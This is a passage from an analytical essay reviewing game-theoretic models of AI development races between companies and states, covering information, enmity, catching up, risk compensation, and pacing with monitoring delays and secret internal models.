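The change of order at m = 6 probably comes from a mistake. When μ is almost zero, all teams have practically the same capability, so each team knows its rival's capability whether or not anyone publishes it. The three information conditions should then give the same safety level. The paper's formulas for no information and public information both give 2/(me). For e = 1 that is 2/m, but the formula for private information gives 2 ln 2/m, or about 1.39/m. At m = 5, the teams would take 0.28 of the precautions under private information and 0.4 under public information.

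The cause seems to be that the derivation adds luck to the rival's capability and then has the rival choose its safety level as if it knew the sum. But in the game the paper describes, a team knows only its capability when it chooses, and the luck comes afterwards.

To see how much this matters, one can solve the private case directly from the payoffs. The table does this for the values in the main figure, using five evenly spaced capability levels instead of a continuous range. Emery and colleagues print average safety levels for private and public information at m = 4 and m = 7, and the table converts these into risks. (The draft gives e as 0.2 for these averages, but that must be a slip for 0.9, since at e = 0.2 level rivals would take every precaution.)

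| Decisiveness m | No information | Private, published | Private, recalculated | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the recalculated values, private information is safer than public information at both m = 4 and m = 7, so the order doesn't change in between. The calculation is coarse, but the same method comes within 0.01 of the published averages for public information, and the differences here are much larger than that.

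The choice of μ and e also makes the published ranking of private and public information sensitive to small errors. At e = 0.9, μ = 1.44 is almost the turning point of the original model, where the two are equally risky. Emery-Xu and colleagues mark this equality at the edge of the figure in a preprint from August 2023. Because the two curves meet when there is no luck, a modest error in either one can determine which is higher elsewhere.

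Public information is still safer in the original model when enmity and μ are low, and it would remain so with a very small amount of luck. But the claim that luck by itself makes public knowledge beneficial rather than dangerous has lost its main support. The other two results seem more reliable. In the recalculation, risk still rises with m, and having no information is still safest. The results for known ties and known gaps don't use the faulty formula.

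### When the loser can cause a disaster too

The extension that lets the loser's precautions count gives the winner's safety level a weight of γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind technologies that need many risky tests, so a team can do damage before it loses.

At a known tie, each team's safety is then 2/(me) multiplied by γ + (1 − e)(1 − γ). When e = 1, the multiplier is γ, so with m = 5 and equal weights (γ = 0.5), each team's safety falls by half, from 0.4 to 0.2, and the risk rises from 60% to 80%. When e = 0.5, with the same m and weights, the multiplier is 0.75, so safety falls by only a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6. The proportional drop is smaller because each team places some value on its rival's safe victory, and its own precautions make that victory safer.

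This is the familiar problem of paying for something that others share. Emery-Xu and colleagues also identify a selection effect. Losers tend to be the less capable teams, and these take less care, so the total risk rises when their choices count for more. In their simulations with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, risk increases steadily as the loser's weight grows, under all three information conditions and at both m = 5 and m = 10. (The private curves presumably inherit the error in the private formula, but the problem of shared benefits arises in any case.)

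Emery and colleagues suggest that γ might be close to 1 if one team suddenly finds an algorithm that gives it the decisive AI, and others can copy a safe version. They put γ closer to one half if progress is gradual and the losers have nearly equal systems by the end. A trailing team with stolen model weights fits the second case better. So a theft could raise the risk in two ways, by closing the gap and by giving the eventual loser a dangerous system of its own.

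### When one state fears a disaster more

The second extension lets states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to consider it worse than autocracies do, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid military casualties. Care over casualties is indirect evidence of how a government would treat AI risks, but the result doesn't depend on which kind of state is more careful.

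As in the original model, fearing a disaster more has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose that m = 5 and two states are known to be equally capable. The bold one considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1), while the cautious one considers losing only half as bad (e = 0.5). Solving the conditions for both states gives the following:

| Pairing | Cautious state's safety | Bold state's safety | Risk |
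|---|---|---|---|
| Two cautious states | 0.80 | – | 20% |
| One of each | 0.58 | 0.50 | 47% |
| Two bold states | – | 0.40 | 60% |

The cautious state takes much less care against a bold rival than against another cautious one, partly because a careless rival's victory is worth less to it, so it will risk more to prevent one. The cautious state still wins only 40% of the time. The bold state is somewhat more careful than it would be against another bold state, but not enough to make up for the cautious state's reduced care. The paper reaches the same general conclusion, that when an autocracy cuts corners, it leads a democracy to take less care too.

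In the original model without luck, only the laggard's enmity mattered. Here both states' attitudes matter, because neither can count on winning or losing.

### Is the present AI race decisive?

Nobody has measured m for AI, but researchers can measure how long leads last and how far the followers trail. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of language models' capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026), the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

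This looks like a race with low decisiveness, since being ahead in one month is a poor predictor of who will be ahead a few months later. But the count is of models, and a company sometimes overtakes its own model, so the lead passes between companies less often than between models. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for instance, OpenAI's o3 is followed by OpenAI's o3-pro.

Some leads are also too small to measure reliably. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025, it scored 144.6 against 142.7, and the margins of error overlapped. So even with published test results, real teams may not be certain who is ahead, let alone by exactly how much.

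Between countries, by contrast, Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. If the outcome were mostly luck, a Chinese model would probably have taken the lead at some point, unless the American advantage in capability is large. The record fits either a modest gap in a race where luck matters little or a wide gap in a race where it matters more, and test scores alone can't show which is correct.

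Models whose weights anyone can download are close behind as well. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. At the frontier's average pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. By either estimate, these downloadable models limit how far a rival can fall behind the leader, even if it steals nothing.

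These figures don't establish how decisive the race is, because m describes who finishes first, while the index only ranks models along the way. A company may also have a better model that it hasn't released. If progress keeps coming from adding computing power to known methods, m could be high even though the lead has changed hands often. It would be higher still if the crucial abilities appeared suddenly at a certain scale, as Emery and colleagues point out. Frequent changes of leader would then mainly show that the top teams are close together. A high m with a small known gap is the most dangerous combination in the race model.

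A decisive race, in which a small lead reliably wins, is also different from a decisive advantage, which gives the winner lasting power over the losers. Roussel and colleagues note that Dung, a co-author, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have challenged the assumption of a decisive advantage in separate work. If they are right, losing is less harmful, so e is lower and a known tie is safer whatever the value of m.

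What teams believe about m may matter more than its true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to take needless risks. As evidence of hype, they cited a survey published in 2022 in which experts put human-level AI decades away. Those answers are too old to be much guide to 2026, but the warning still follows from the model. Two bitter rivals who know they are level take every precaution if both think m is 2, but only a fifth of the precautions if both think it is 10. David Sacks's view that every month counts implies a high m. If leaders on both sides hold that view when a theft becomes public, they will cut precautions even if the race depends mostly on luck.

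## Why a laggard that catches up can become more careful

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once and the race then ends. A real state can also hold a technology back until it understands it better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add this option to a race between two states and find that bitter rivals can be safer when they are level than when one is behind. The paper is a draft marked preliminary and has probably not appeared in a journal, since Fudenberg and Koh still cited it as a working paper in September 2026.

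### Deploying now or waiting

The two states want a technology, such as an AI cyberweapon or a swarm of autonomous drones, that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state first uses it successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version, up to its own knowledge level. Higher versions are more likely to succeed.

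A state at level 1 or 2 that deploys the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ0. If it deploys a version one step below its knowledge, the probability is only δ1. The newest version is riskier because the state has had the least time to test it and work out safe procedures for using it. Stafford and colleagues quote Geist and Lohn of RAND, who expect the greatest danger right after AI makes something newly possible. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster or failure.

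Below level 3, an attempt can also fail harmlessly, with probability σ1 for version 1 and σ2 for version 2. The paper's main example uses δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 0.75. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 moves up a level with probability α = 0.01. Stafford and colleagues vary σ1, which the model's other conditions keep between 0.85 and 0.89 in this example. With σ1 = 0.87, a single attempt has these possible outcomes:

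| Knowledge level | Version deployed | Disaster | Victory | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 12% | 87% |
| 2 | 2 | 11% | 14% | 75% |

The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get −1. These are the original race model's payoffs minus 1. Since e is below 1, losing is always better than a disaster.

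### One period of the race

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and both deploy version 1. The state that deploys the higher version goes first, but here the versions are the same, so a coin toss decides. If the first attempt ends in victory or disaster, the race is over. Otherwise the other state makes its attempt.

In this period, the leader has an 11.2% chance of winning and the laggard a 1.9% chance. The chance of a disaster is 11.2%, and the laggard causes more than nine in ten disasters. In the remaining 76% of cases, neither state wins, there is no disaster, and each state has its 1% chance of learning more. If the leader reaches level 3, it wins in the next period. If only the laggard moves up, the two are tied and both can deploy version 1 at a risk of 1%.

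### When the laggard gambles

Whether the laggard deploys depends on what it expects to lose by waiting. Let L be that expected loss. If the laggard makes an attempt, it loses 1 with probability 0.11 and nothing with probability 0.02. With probability 0.87 the attempt changes nothing, and it still expects to lose L. So it gains by deploying if, roughly,

0.11 + 0.87L < L, which means 0.13L > 0.11.

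A laggard gambles only if L is above about 0.85. L is close to e because a laggard that waits will probably lose the race, so it must consider defeat almost as bad as a disaster to gamble.

The 0.13 in this condition is 1 − σ1, the chance that an attempt with version 1 ends the race in either victory or disaster. Stafford and colleagues call it low-tech performance. With the risk of disaster held fixed, a higher value means a better chance of winning. Enmity and low-tech performance can partly replace each other, so the paper's main result uses their product. That result compares a tie at level 2 with a gap in which the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1.

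They prove that there is a threshold τ with three cases, provided that δ1 is low enough, δ0 is intermediate and learning is either slow enough or fast enough:

- If e(1 − σ1) > τ, the laggard gambles while it is behind, and the gap is riskier than the tie.
- If 2δ1 < e(1 − σ1) ≤ τ, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and the tie is riskier than the gap.
- If e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1, nobody deploys before reaching level 3, and there is no risk in either situation.

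The lower limit, 2δ1, comes from the choice two tied states face. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of losing and so expects to lose e/2. Deploying version 1 adds a risk δ1 but ends the wait with probability 1 − σ1, so it is worthwhile only if (1 − σ1)e/2 is larger than δ1.

In the example, the lower limit is 0.02, and the paper's bounds place τ between that limit and 0.15. Solving the example directly gives a τ of about 0.11. If low-tech performance is 0.12, the laggard gambles when e is above 0.94. This threshold falls to 0.86 if low-tech performance is 0.13 and to 0.79 if it is 0.14.

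The chart in the paper shows where the gap is riskier and where the tie is, but not by how much. The sizes follow from the rules of the model. With low-tech performance at 0.13, they are:

| Enmity e | e(1 − σ1) | Choices while one state is behind | Risk from the gap | Risk from the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.16 | 0.021 | Both wait | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | Leader deploys version 1, laggard waits | 7.2% | 7.2% |
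| 0.9 | 0.117 | Both deploy version 1 | 44% | 7.2% |

These are the chances that a race starting from that position ever ends in disaster. At e = 0.5, the tie is only a few hundredths of a percentage point riskier, because the leader deploys version 1 whether or not the laggard has caught up. At e = 0.9, catching up cuts the risk to a sixth of what it was. The former laggard can now use version 1 with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%, and its chance of winning with each attempt rises from 2% to 12%. Trying version 2 instead would raise its chance of winning only to 14% and bring the risk back to 11%.

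Catching up does more harm when states learn quickly, because waiting is then a real alternative to deploying. In another of the paper's examples, σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05, δ1 = 0.05 and α = 0.25. With e = 0.3 and δ0 = 0.25, both states wait while one is behind, and the risk is 3.7%. If the laggard catches up, both deploy version 1 and the risk rises to 8.7%.

### How far to trust the safer tie

The 44% depends on the laggard making an attempt that is more than five times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. The laggard accepts these odds only because losing the race already means a loss of 0.9. The gamble reduces its own expected loss from about 0.88 to 0.87 but increases the leader's from about 0.10 to 0.51. The leader would therefore gain a great deal by offering the laggard something in return for not gambling, and a small concession would be enough if both sides trusted the deal. *The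 IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact of this sort, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

The 7% is optimistic in a different way, because Stafford and colleagues use the lowest-risk equilibrium when the game has several. They acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on it. At e = 0.9, the tie in the example also has an equilibrium in which both states deploy version 2 because each expects the other to. The risk is then 43%, so the laggard's catching up has barely reduced it. In this example, a tie is therefore much safer than a gap only if each state expects the other to show restraint.

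A laggard does not necessarily become steadily more careful as it improves. One so far behind that it couldn't win even by cutting corners has no reason to try, and Stafford and colleagues say the overall risk is then often at its lowest. They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are hopelessly behind give up, those who are neck and neck don't need to cheat, and the temptation is strongest for a runner who could win only by taking a shortcut. A laggard that closes part of the gap may therefore be more dangerous than one that closes none of it or all of it.

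*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, which is some evidence of this behaviour.

The main result also holds with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. With three states, a tie is safest if enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and a single leader with two laggards is safest if either is fairly low. At intermediate values, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest combination. Stafford and colleagues find largely similar results when even level 3 is not fully safe.

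### Why the leader may hurry too

A reckless laggard also gives the leader a reason to deploy earlier than it would against a patient rival. While the leader waits, the laggard keeps making attempts that could harm them both, and the leader can stop these attempts by winning. The leader also gets to go first if it chooses a higher version than the laggard.

In the example with e = 0.9, if the leader waited while the laggard gambled in every period, the race would end in disaster 75% of the time. Deploying version 1 lowers the risk to 44%, because the leader often wins before the laggard does any damage. Deploying version 2 would end the race even sooner, but that version is so dangerous that the risk would be 54%. So the leader chooses version 1. Stafford and colleagues find that, with other values, the leader sometimes deploys its most powerful version.

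They compare this motive to the incentive for a preventive attack, where a state strikes because it expects to be worse off if it waits. The leader may also hurry because the laggard could catch up. With these numbers, a leader whose e is above about 0.18 deploys version 1 even against a laggard that waits. If a disaster harmed only the state responsible, the leader would have no need to prevent the laggard's mistakes, but both would still compete to be first.

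### Safer technology can tempt states to deploy it

Making a technology safer reduces the danger of each deployment, but it also makes states more willing to deploy. This second effect is called risk compensation, and it can be the larger of the two. The fast-learning example shows this when δ0, the risk from the most powerful version a state can build, falls from 25% to 15%. The table gives the overall risk of disaster when one state starts out behind, again calculated from the model's rules:

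| Enmity e | Overall risk at δ0 = 25% | Overall risk at δ0 = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 16% |

At e = 0.3, both states wait when the risk is 25%, but when it falls to 15%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. At e = 0.6, they deploy it at both risk levels, so the improvement makes them safer. Risk compensation is therefore more of a problem between moderate rivals than between bitter ones, who show little restraint even when the risk is higher. For the moderate rivals, even cutting δ0 to 5%, the lowest possible value in the example, would leave an overall risk of about 5%, higher than the 3.7% they began with.

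Stafford and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur when the rivals are tied, and they find numerically that it can also occur when one is ahead. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results with rival powers until those results substantially reduce the risk. Another option is to make the less powerful version safer, so that states have more reason to choose it.

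The sudden jumps in risk come partly from the small number of choices. A state that can only deploy version 1, version 2 or nothing will switch all at once when the risk crosses a threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead lets labs choose their speed on a continuous scale. In its calibrated example, three racing labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. If every lab had to spend 25% but they kept racing, the risk would fall to about 54%. A common limit on speed would reduce it to about 4%.

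### Why the result differs from the rule Δ/e

Under the rule that the leader's safety is Δ/e, two teams that know they are level take no precautions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two level states with e = 0.9 can settle on a version that carries a 1% risk per attempt. In both models the two sides know the size of the gap, so the results differ because of other assumptions.

One reason is that a state can wait. In the original model, a team with a slightly lower score always loses and has no second chance. In the example here, a rival that deploys version 1 fails harmlessly 87% of the time, so a state that holds back for one period will probably still be in the race in the next, and it may know more by then.

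Knowledge also makes a given version safer to deploy. At level 2, the best available shortcut raises the chance of winning by two percentage points and the risk of disaster by ten, so the undercutting seen in the original model can stop while both states are still fairly careful.

A laggard can also win, so its choices matter. In the original model, the laggard never wins in equilibrium, so its recklessness does harm only by forcing the leader to hurry. Once it can succeed or cause a disaster, making it more careful can reduce the risk.

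These three assumptions aren't quite enough to reverse the result. The model with luck by Emery-Xu and colleagues also lets the laggard win, and a bitter laggard in that model also becomes more careful when it catches up. But in the earlier example with m = 5, the leader gave up more caution than the laggard gained, so the total risk went up. In Stafford and colleagues' example with e = 0.9, the leader deploys version 1 both when it is ahead and when it is level, so it has no extra caution to give up. A leader that was using a long lead to wait for level 3 would have more caution to give up.

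Whether catching up reduces risk depends on how careful each side was before. If the leader was cautious and the laggard had given up, closing the gap makes both more dangerous. If the laggard was already cutting corners on safety and the leader was hurrying to stop it, drawing level may reduce risk. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a different model, where the laggard develops at full speed until it catches up, after which both can pause.

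### A world without secrets

Stafford and colleagues consider what would happen if cyberattacks became so much stronger than defences that great powers could no longer keep technical secrets from each other. Their states always know each other's levels, so the change here is that the knowledge itself spreads. They expect effects in both directions:

- If openness brings two bitter rivals to the same level, both should take less risk than if one were still behind.
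- If it turns a laggard that had no chance into one that has some chance, the risk could rise dramatically.
- It may also bring more states into the race. Two level powers can hold back because each hopes to be first to a version that is both safe and effective, but that hope shrinks as competitors are added.
- A state with a temporary lead has a reason to use it quickly, and to take greater risks, before others catch up.

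They present these as matters for further study, not as results of the model. The last effect seems especially important if a leader expects its secrets to leak, because it could become less careful before anyone steals them.

Stafford and colleagues are similarly cautious in their advice to third countries. When a laggard is about to gamble, third countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard stops competing. But these policies are opposites, and a mistake about the laggard's enmity or ability could make either one harmful. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying.

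The case for letting a laggard catch up also depends on what it acquires. In the model, a single knowledge level determines both how powerful a system a state can build and how safely it can use a weaker one. A state that caught up by stealing might get the power without the understanding. It could then deploy a stronger system but would still face the high risk of working at the limit of its knowledge.

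## How watching a rival can let both sides slow down

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state holds back because it will understand the technology better later. In two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, a team has another reason to slow down, because a rival that can see it slow down may do the same. Teams in *Racing to Ruin* can stop but never start again, while those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed two months later, can pause and resume.

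In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to pace the frontier, meaning to slow development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him. His call prompted the later paper, in which Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

### When stopping is permanent

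In *Racing to Ruin*, two teams start level and develop at the same constant speed until they stop, so a team's capability equals the time it has spent developing. Each team earns profits throughout, which rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while at least one team is developing, and it permanently ends both teams' profits. The risk of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard λ, depends on the more advanced team's capability. If both teams stop before a disaster, they keep earning profits from what they have built.

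Suppose a team's rival has just stopped. If the team continues for another moment, its profits grow by some percentage, but it risks losing everything it would ever earn. Continuing is worthwhile as long as its profits grow at a rate above λ.

This gives a ceiling for the race, the point where λ catches up with the growth rate a team can achieve against a level rival. Under perfect transparency, when each team immediately sees the other stop, no equilibrium goes beyond the ceiling. A team that stops there knows that its rival will see this, will no longer gain by continuing and will stop too, so either team can end the race by itself.

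The ceiling may still be dangerously high. In one of the paper's examples, teams compete for shares of a prize that also grows with their own capability. When they are level, further development raises a team's profits at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from the growing prize and 0.5 from taking a larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time. By then, the probability that a disaster has occurred is 78%. If the shares were fixed, both teams would stop after about one unit, with a 22% risk of disaster.

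The race also always goes at least as far as a team would take it if its rival had never started, which in this example is about 1.9 units, with a risk of 44%. The teams either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times before it, because if they stopped together any earlier, each would gain by going a little further once the other had stopped.

### When news of a stop arrives late

If a team stops and its rival doesn't notice for a while, the rival keeps developing, so the hazard continues and the team that stopped loses ground. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having the news arrive after a random delay. In their example, a team's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β = 0.25. The hazard is constant at λ = 1, and teams discount future profits at r = 0.1. With time measured in years, a race leads to disaster after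 one year on average. Because λ is higher than α, both teams would stop immediately under perfect transparency.

Their formulas give the following values, as multiples of a team's current annual profit:

| What happens | Value to the team |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The team stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

A team that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival notices. If this comes to less than 1.18, neither team wants to stop first, and racing forever is an equilibrium. This happens when news arrives at a rate below

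rα/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 in the example, or an average delay of more than 15 years.

That is a very long delay in a race that lasts one year on average. At the threshold, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing before a disaster, but stopping together is worth so much more than racing that a team would take this chance. Less patient teams need faster news. If r were 1 instead of 0.1, racing forever would be an equilibrium at any average delay above a year and a half. Even then, stopping together would also be an equilibrium, because each team would stop if it expected the other to.

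With faster news, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium in this example, but each team would still like to stop second, since whoever continues for longer ends up ahead. The result is a war of attrition, in which both teams lose for as long as neither stops. If the average delay is T years, where T is small, a team gains about 7.5 × T by stopping second rather than first, but loses about 7.5 for each year that both hold out. Holding out for much longer than T therefore loses more than it could gain, so the war of attrition is short when news is fast. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions on profits and hazards, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the delay.

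### When a rival might never stop

So far, each team has been certain that its rival would stop once stopping was in the rival's interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. A real example might be a company whose leaders don't believe in the danger. In this model, trust is the probability a team assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational teams can stop in two ways, and trust matters for both:

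- One team stops first and hopes that its rival will notice and follow. Faster news makes this more attractive, so less trust is needed.
- Both teams stop at an agreed time. Each is then tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. Faster news makes this check cheaper, so more trust is needed to resist the temptation. If both teams insist on checking, neither stops.

In the example, these are the levels of trust required:

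| Average delay of news | Stopping together is possible with trust of at least | Stopping first pays with trust above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 15 months | 11% | 13% |

When trust is below both levels, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. In the middle row, when trust is between 9% and 17%, rational teams may either stop together immediately or race forever. Above 17%, racing forever becomes unlikely. With 50% trust and a two-year delay, the probability that two rational teams never stop is at most 4.4%.

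Better monitoring can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. If trust is 8.3%, the teams can stop together when the delay is four years, but they always race when it is two years. If the delay falls to half a year, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the race can end again.

So for a team thinking of stopping first, transparency and trust can partly replace each other, whereas for teams that plan to stop together, more transparency has to come with more trust. In the example, a team with trust below about 5% won't stop first even if news is instant. The thresholds are this low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

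### When teams can pause and restart

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development ends, but a powerful system might remain dangerous for as long as it exists. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in that case a team would stop only if further development made the risk grow fast enough. A high but constant risk would not make the team stop, because stopping wouldn't remove it. Teams that already face a high risk also have less to lose from adding to it.

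*Cooperating against Catastrophe* builds such lasting risk into the model and adds safety research. Two teams each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability the world can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero while the more capable team is at or below the threshold. When that team is above it, the hazard is positive and may grow with the distance. A disaster again ends both teams' profits.

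At capabilities A and B, a team earns exp(αA − βB) per unit of time, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress thus raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing:

- Under racing, both teams develop at full speed whatever happens.
- Under pacing, teams that are level on the safety threshold advance at speed g, so they stay exactly on it and run no risk. If one team is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait for it.

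To see when each is an equilibrium, suppose that the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold and that the teams start level on it. If they pace together, their profits grow at a rate g(α − β). If they race together, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an additional discount rate. As multiples of current profit, the two choices are worth

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

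racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more than racing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below that value, pacing can't last, because either team would gain by racing whatever the other did.

The upper limit comes from the case where the leader's rival races no matter what. If the leader slows to the safety speed, it avoids the hazard λ, but its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α. Its rival doesn't slow down in return, so the leader gets no compensation through β. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α, and then racing no matter what is no longer an equilibrium.

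With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. (If the unit of time is a decade, r = 3 means that teams discount at a rate of 30% a year, and a hazard of 0.9 is about 9% a year.) The third column below is for a leader far ahead of a rival that never slows down:

| Hazard λ | Both pace | Leader paces, rival always races | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.435 | Racing |
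| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.313 | Pacing |

If the hazard increases with distance from the threshold, the same limits apply to the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

A greater danger therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, while a discovery that cut the hazard from 0.9 to 0.3 would rule out lasting pacing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a related effect, risk compensation, in which safer technology could tempt states to deploy it. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because it lets teams advance more quickly without risk. With the hazard at 0.3, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 makes pacing possible, and raising it to 0.9 makes pacing the only one of the two that is an equilibrium.

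Rivalry also has a different effect here than enmity has in the one-shot models. When β is larger, a team loses more from its rival's progress, so both teams gain less from racing together, and the lower limit falls. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 makes pacing possible at a hazard of 0.25.

### What leaders do at a gap

The hazard depends only on the more capable team, so the trailing team's speed doesn't affect it. The trailing team therefore has no reason to hold back and races until it catches up.

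The leader has to decide whether to let the laggard catch up. Suppose that λ = 0.9 and the leader is on the safety threshold with a gap of 0.1. Racing forever is worth 0.345 to the leader. If it paces instead, the laggard draws level after 0.2 units of time. Pacing is worth 0.370 if the laggard then paces too, but only 0.340 if the laggard keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. (Fudenberg and Koh give the same racing and failed-pause values for an example in which the hazard grows with distance.) Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up.

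A larger gap makes the leader less willing to wait, because the laggard takes longer to catch up and the benefits of mutual pacing arrive later. With these numbers, a leader on the threshold waits if the gap is below about 0.29 and otherwise races forever. Under the rule Δ/e in the original race model, by contrast, a larger gap never made the leader less careful.

Whether the teams pause also depends on how far the leader is above the safety threshold. Two tied teams slightly above it pause until safety research catches up. If they are more than 0.06 above it, they race, because during a pause they would lose growth and still face the hazard. With a decade as the unit of time, 0.06 is about 15 months of safety research. A theft that turned a gap into a tie could lead to pacing only if the frontier was close enough to the threshold.

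In some cases, the leader races past the threshold before pausing, which can be worthwhile when the hazard is still small just above it. If the hazard is constant, a leader at or above the threshold either pauses immediately or never pauses.

These calculations assume that both teams know where the safety threshold is, how fast it moves and how dangerous it is to cross. Real companies disagree about all three. If two teams are equally capable, but one thinks they are both just above the threshold and the other thinks they are both far above it, the first wants to pause and the second sees no point in pausing.

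### Racing in secret

AI companies usually have stronger models internally than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a lag L between developing a new capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible to rivals, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only when it is deployed. A team that has promised to pace can therefore race in secret for a time L. When its rival finds out, the team has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close if both race from then on.

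Suppose again that λ = 0.9, so pacing is worth 0.400. A secret race is worth this much:

| Lag L | Value of racing in secret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.372 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

If secret racing is discovered within 0.61 units of time, the threat of a race after discovery is enough to keep both teams pacing. With a longer lag, a team gains by racing in secret, and no equilibrium of the kind studied keeps the teams pacing. If the unit is a decade, this limit is about six years, far longer than companies keep their models internal.

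But the critical lag shrinks quickly when the hazard is lower. It is about two years at λ = 0.7, less than 11 months at λ = 0.6, and zero at the lower limit of 0.5. At a hazard of 1 or more, the teams can pace however long the lag is, because a team wouldn't benefit from racing even in secret. Hidden capabilities therefore matter most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy it. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, could follow the work from inside the company. A rival would then learn of a secret race sooner, which would make racing in secret less attractive.

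The model probably understates the danger of secret racing because it assumes that a system creates no risk until its owner deploys it. A company's internal systems could cause harm before release, so a team that raced in secret might cause a disaster before its rival knew the race had resumed. But the team would also bear that risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive.

### Why seeing the rival helps here

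In the one-shot models, a team can cut its precautions without fearing a response, so a team that knows the gap is small mainly learns how small a cut would let it overtake. In the models with pausing, a team that speeds up gains only until its rival notices and starts racing too, so it gains less if the rival notices sooner.

Comparing the two papers shows that the ability to restart is important for getting both teams to slow down. Take α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a hazard of 0.4, with a safety threshold that hardly moves. If stopping is permanent, a team whose rival has stopped gains by continuing, since α is higher than the hazard. Both teams therefore race forever, even if they see each other perfectly. If they can restart, both can hold back, because each knows that if it raced, the other would resume racing too.

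In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, watching a rival can let both teams slow down under a wide range of profit functions. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is possible if and only if both teams always prefer it to racing. They can sustain it by threatening to race forever after any departure. The model assumes that news of a secret race is always true. Without that assumption, a false report could start a permanent race between two teams that had both kept their promise. By contrast, under the ordinary pacing strategy, if one team briefly spurts ahead, the other can catch up and both can pace again.

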